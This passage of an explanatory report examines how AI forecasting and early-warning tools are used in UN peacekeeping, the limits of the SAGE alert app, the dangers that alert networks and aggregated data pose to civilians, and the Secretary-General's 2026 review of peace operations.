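The UN has already tried to shorten the delay with an early-warning app built on SAGE. Staff in several missions could use it to alert everyone concerned to an incident and ask for recommendations. According to Sarfati, the alerts had to pass through many layers before they went out. Soldiers who rotate frequently also needed a lot of training to use the app, and it was unclear whether they would be held accountable for failing to respond. Sarfati concludes that the app did not live up to its promise. A more accurate model would not have removed these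 obstacles.

More recent figures are better but incomplete. The United Nations reported in October 2025 that its mission in the DRC had responded to 832 early-warning alerts in North Kivu and Ituri, even though the M23 armed group and joint operations by the Congolese and Ugandan armies restricted its movement. The mission also deployed 52 mobile bases in Ituri after deadly attacks. Like the number of targets that Maven helped to process in Iran, the number of alerts answered measures volume. The report doesn't give the total number of alerts, how quickly peacekeepers responded or how often they arrived in time.

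Software that drafts plans faster, like the tools in the Air Force's trials, would help little if a roadblock held up the patrol for two days. Money for helicopters or an agreement with whoever controls the road would help much more. Sarfati warns that better forecasts could even damage a mission's reputation if it predicted an attack but could not show that it had acted on the prediction.

### Harm from the data

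Collecting information can endanger the people who supply it. The mission in the DRC gave new telephones or radios to civilians in its alert networks. Oksamytna explains that the devices made recipients visible to hostile groups, caused resentment among their neighbours, and may have attracted people who wanted a telephone but were badly placed to give warnings. The mission later switched to free hotlines and prepaid cards for contacts whom communities chose. In Mali, fear of reprisals made such a network unfeasible.

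The data can endanger people even after names are removed. Oksamytna warns that patterns in aggregated data may expose an ethnic or social group to attack. A forecast combined with patrol plans would be more dangerous, because it would show an armed group which villages the mission considers vulnerable and when nobody will be guarding them. An intruder could also alter the records, for instance by deleting incidents from a district before an attack. Duursma and Karlsrud point out that good forecasts require sharing data, which makes it less secure because each additional office with access could leak it.

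Some risks depend on who supplies the AI. Challenges Forum notes that the dominant AI systems come from the United States, and argues that using them uncritically would probably bias early warning and the distribution of aid. It also warns that a tool that a mission buys to protect civilians may have been used in atrocities elsewhere. The host government, or the people the mission was meant to protect, might then stop trusting the mission.

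### The Secretary-General's 2026 review

Secretary-General António Guterres submitted a review of all UN peace operations on 20 August 2026, according to United Nations Peace Operations' *Review on the future of all forms of UN peace operations*. WAM reports that the review calls for re-examining missions' command and control arrangements and giving mission leaders more power to move resources as conditions change. That power would make forecasts more useful, because leaders could move troops in response to a warning. Guterres also wants to close the technology gap in peace operations. WAM's summary mentions AI chiefly as one of the dangers that missions face in modern conflicts.

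Member states broadly welcomed the technology plans, with reservations. The United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing by the Secretary-General* transcribes the 26 August debate, in which Australia called for faster but responsible use of new technology and better early warning. Morocco, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members supply most peacekeepers, supported closing the technology gap but insisted on consent, impartiality and limits on the use of force. Russia argued that technical solutions can't settle political problems.

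The review may have little effect on what missions can buy. ISS Africa's *UN peace operations review may struggle to deliver for Africa* notes that the new Secretary-General who takes office in January 2027 may not prioritise the review's 47 recommendations. It puts the cuts to peacekeeping budgets at nearly $500 million. It also argues that the review doesn't resolve the "crisis of consent", in which host governments have a growing say over missions, as when Mali's military rulers pressed the UN to leave in 2023. The closures that save money also remove the patrols and local contacts that supply data, even as shrinking budgets make technology look attractive as a replacement for people. Lacroix told the Security Council in April that technology alone was not a solution.

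Guterres told member states that the UN should deploy peacekeepers only where there is a peace agreement or at least a robust ceasefire. This proposal could make AI in missions more reliable without changing the software, because watching an agreed line is a repetitive task with fairly clear rules, and cameras can cover much of it, as in Cyprus. Current tools would be much better suited to new missions of that kind than they are to the DRC. The proposal would not help civilians in places without a ceasefire.
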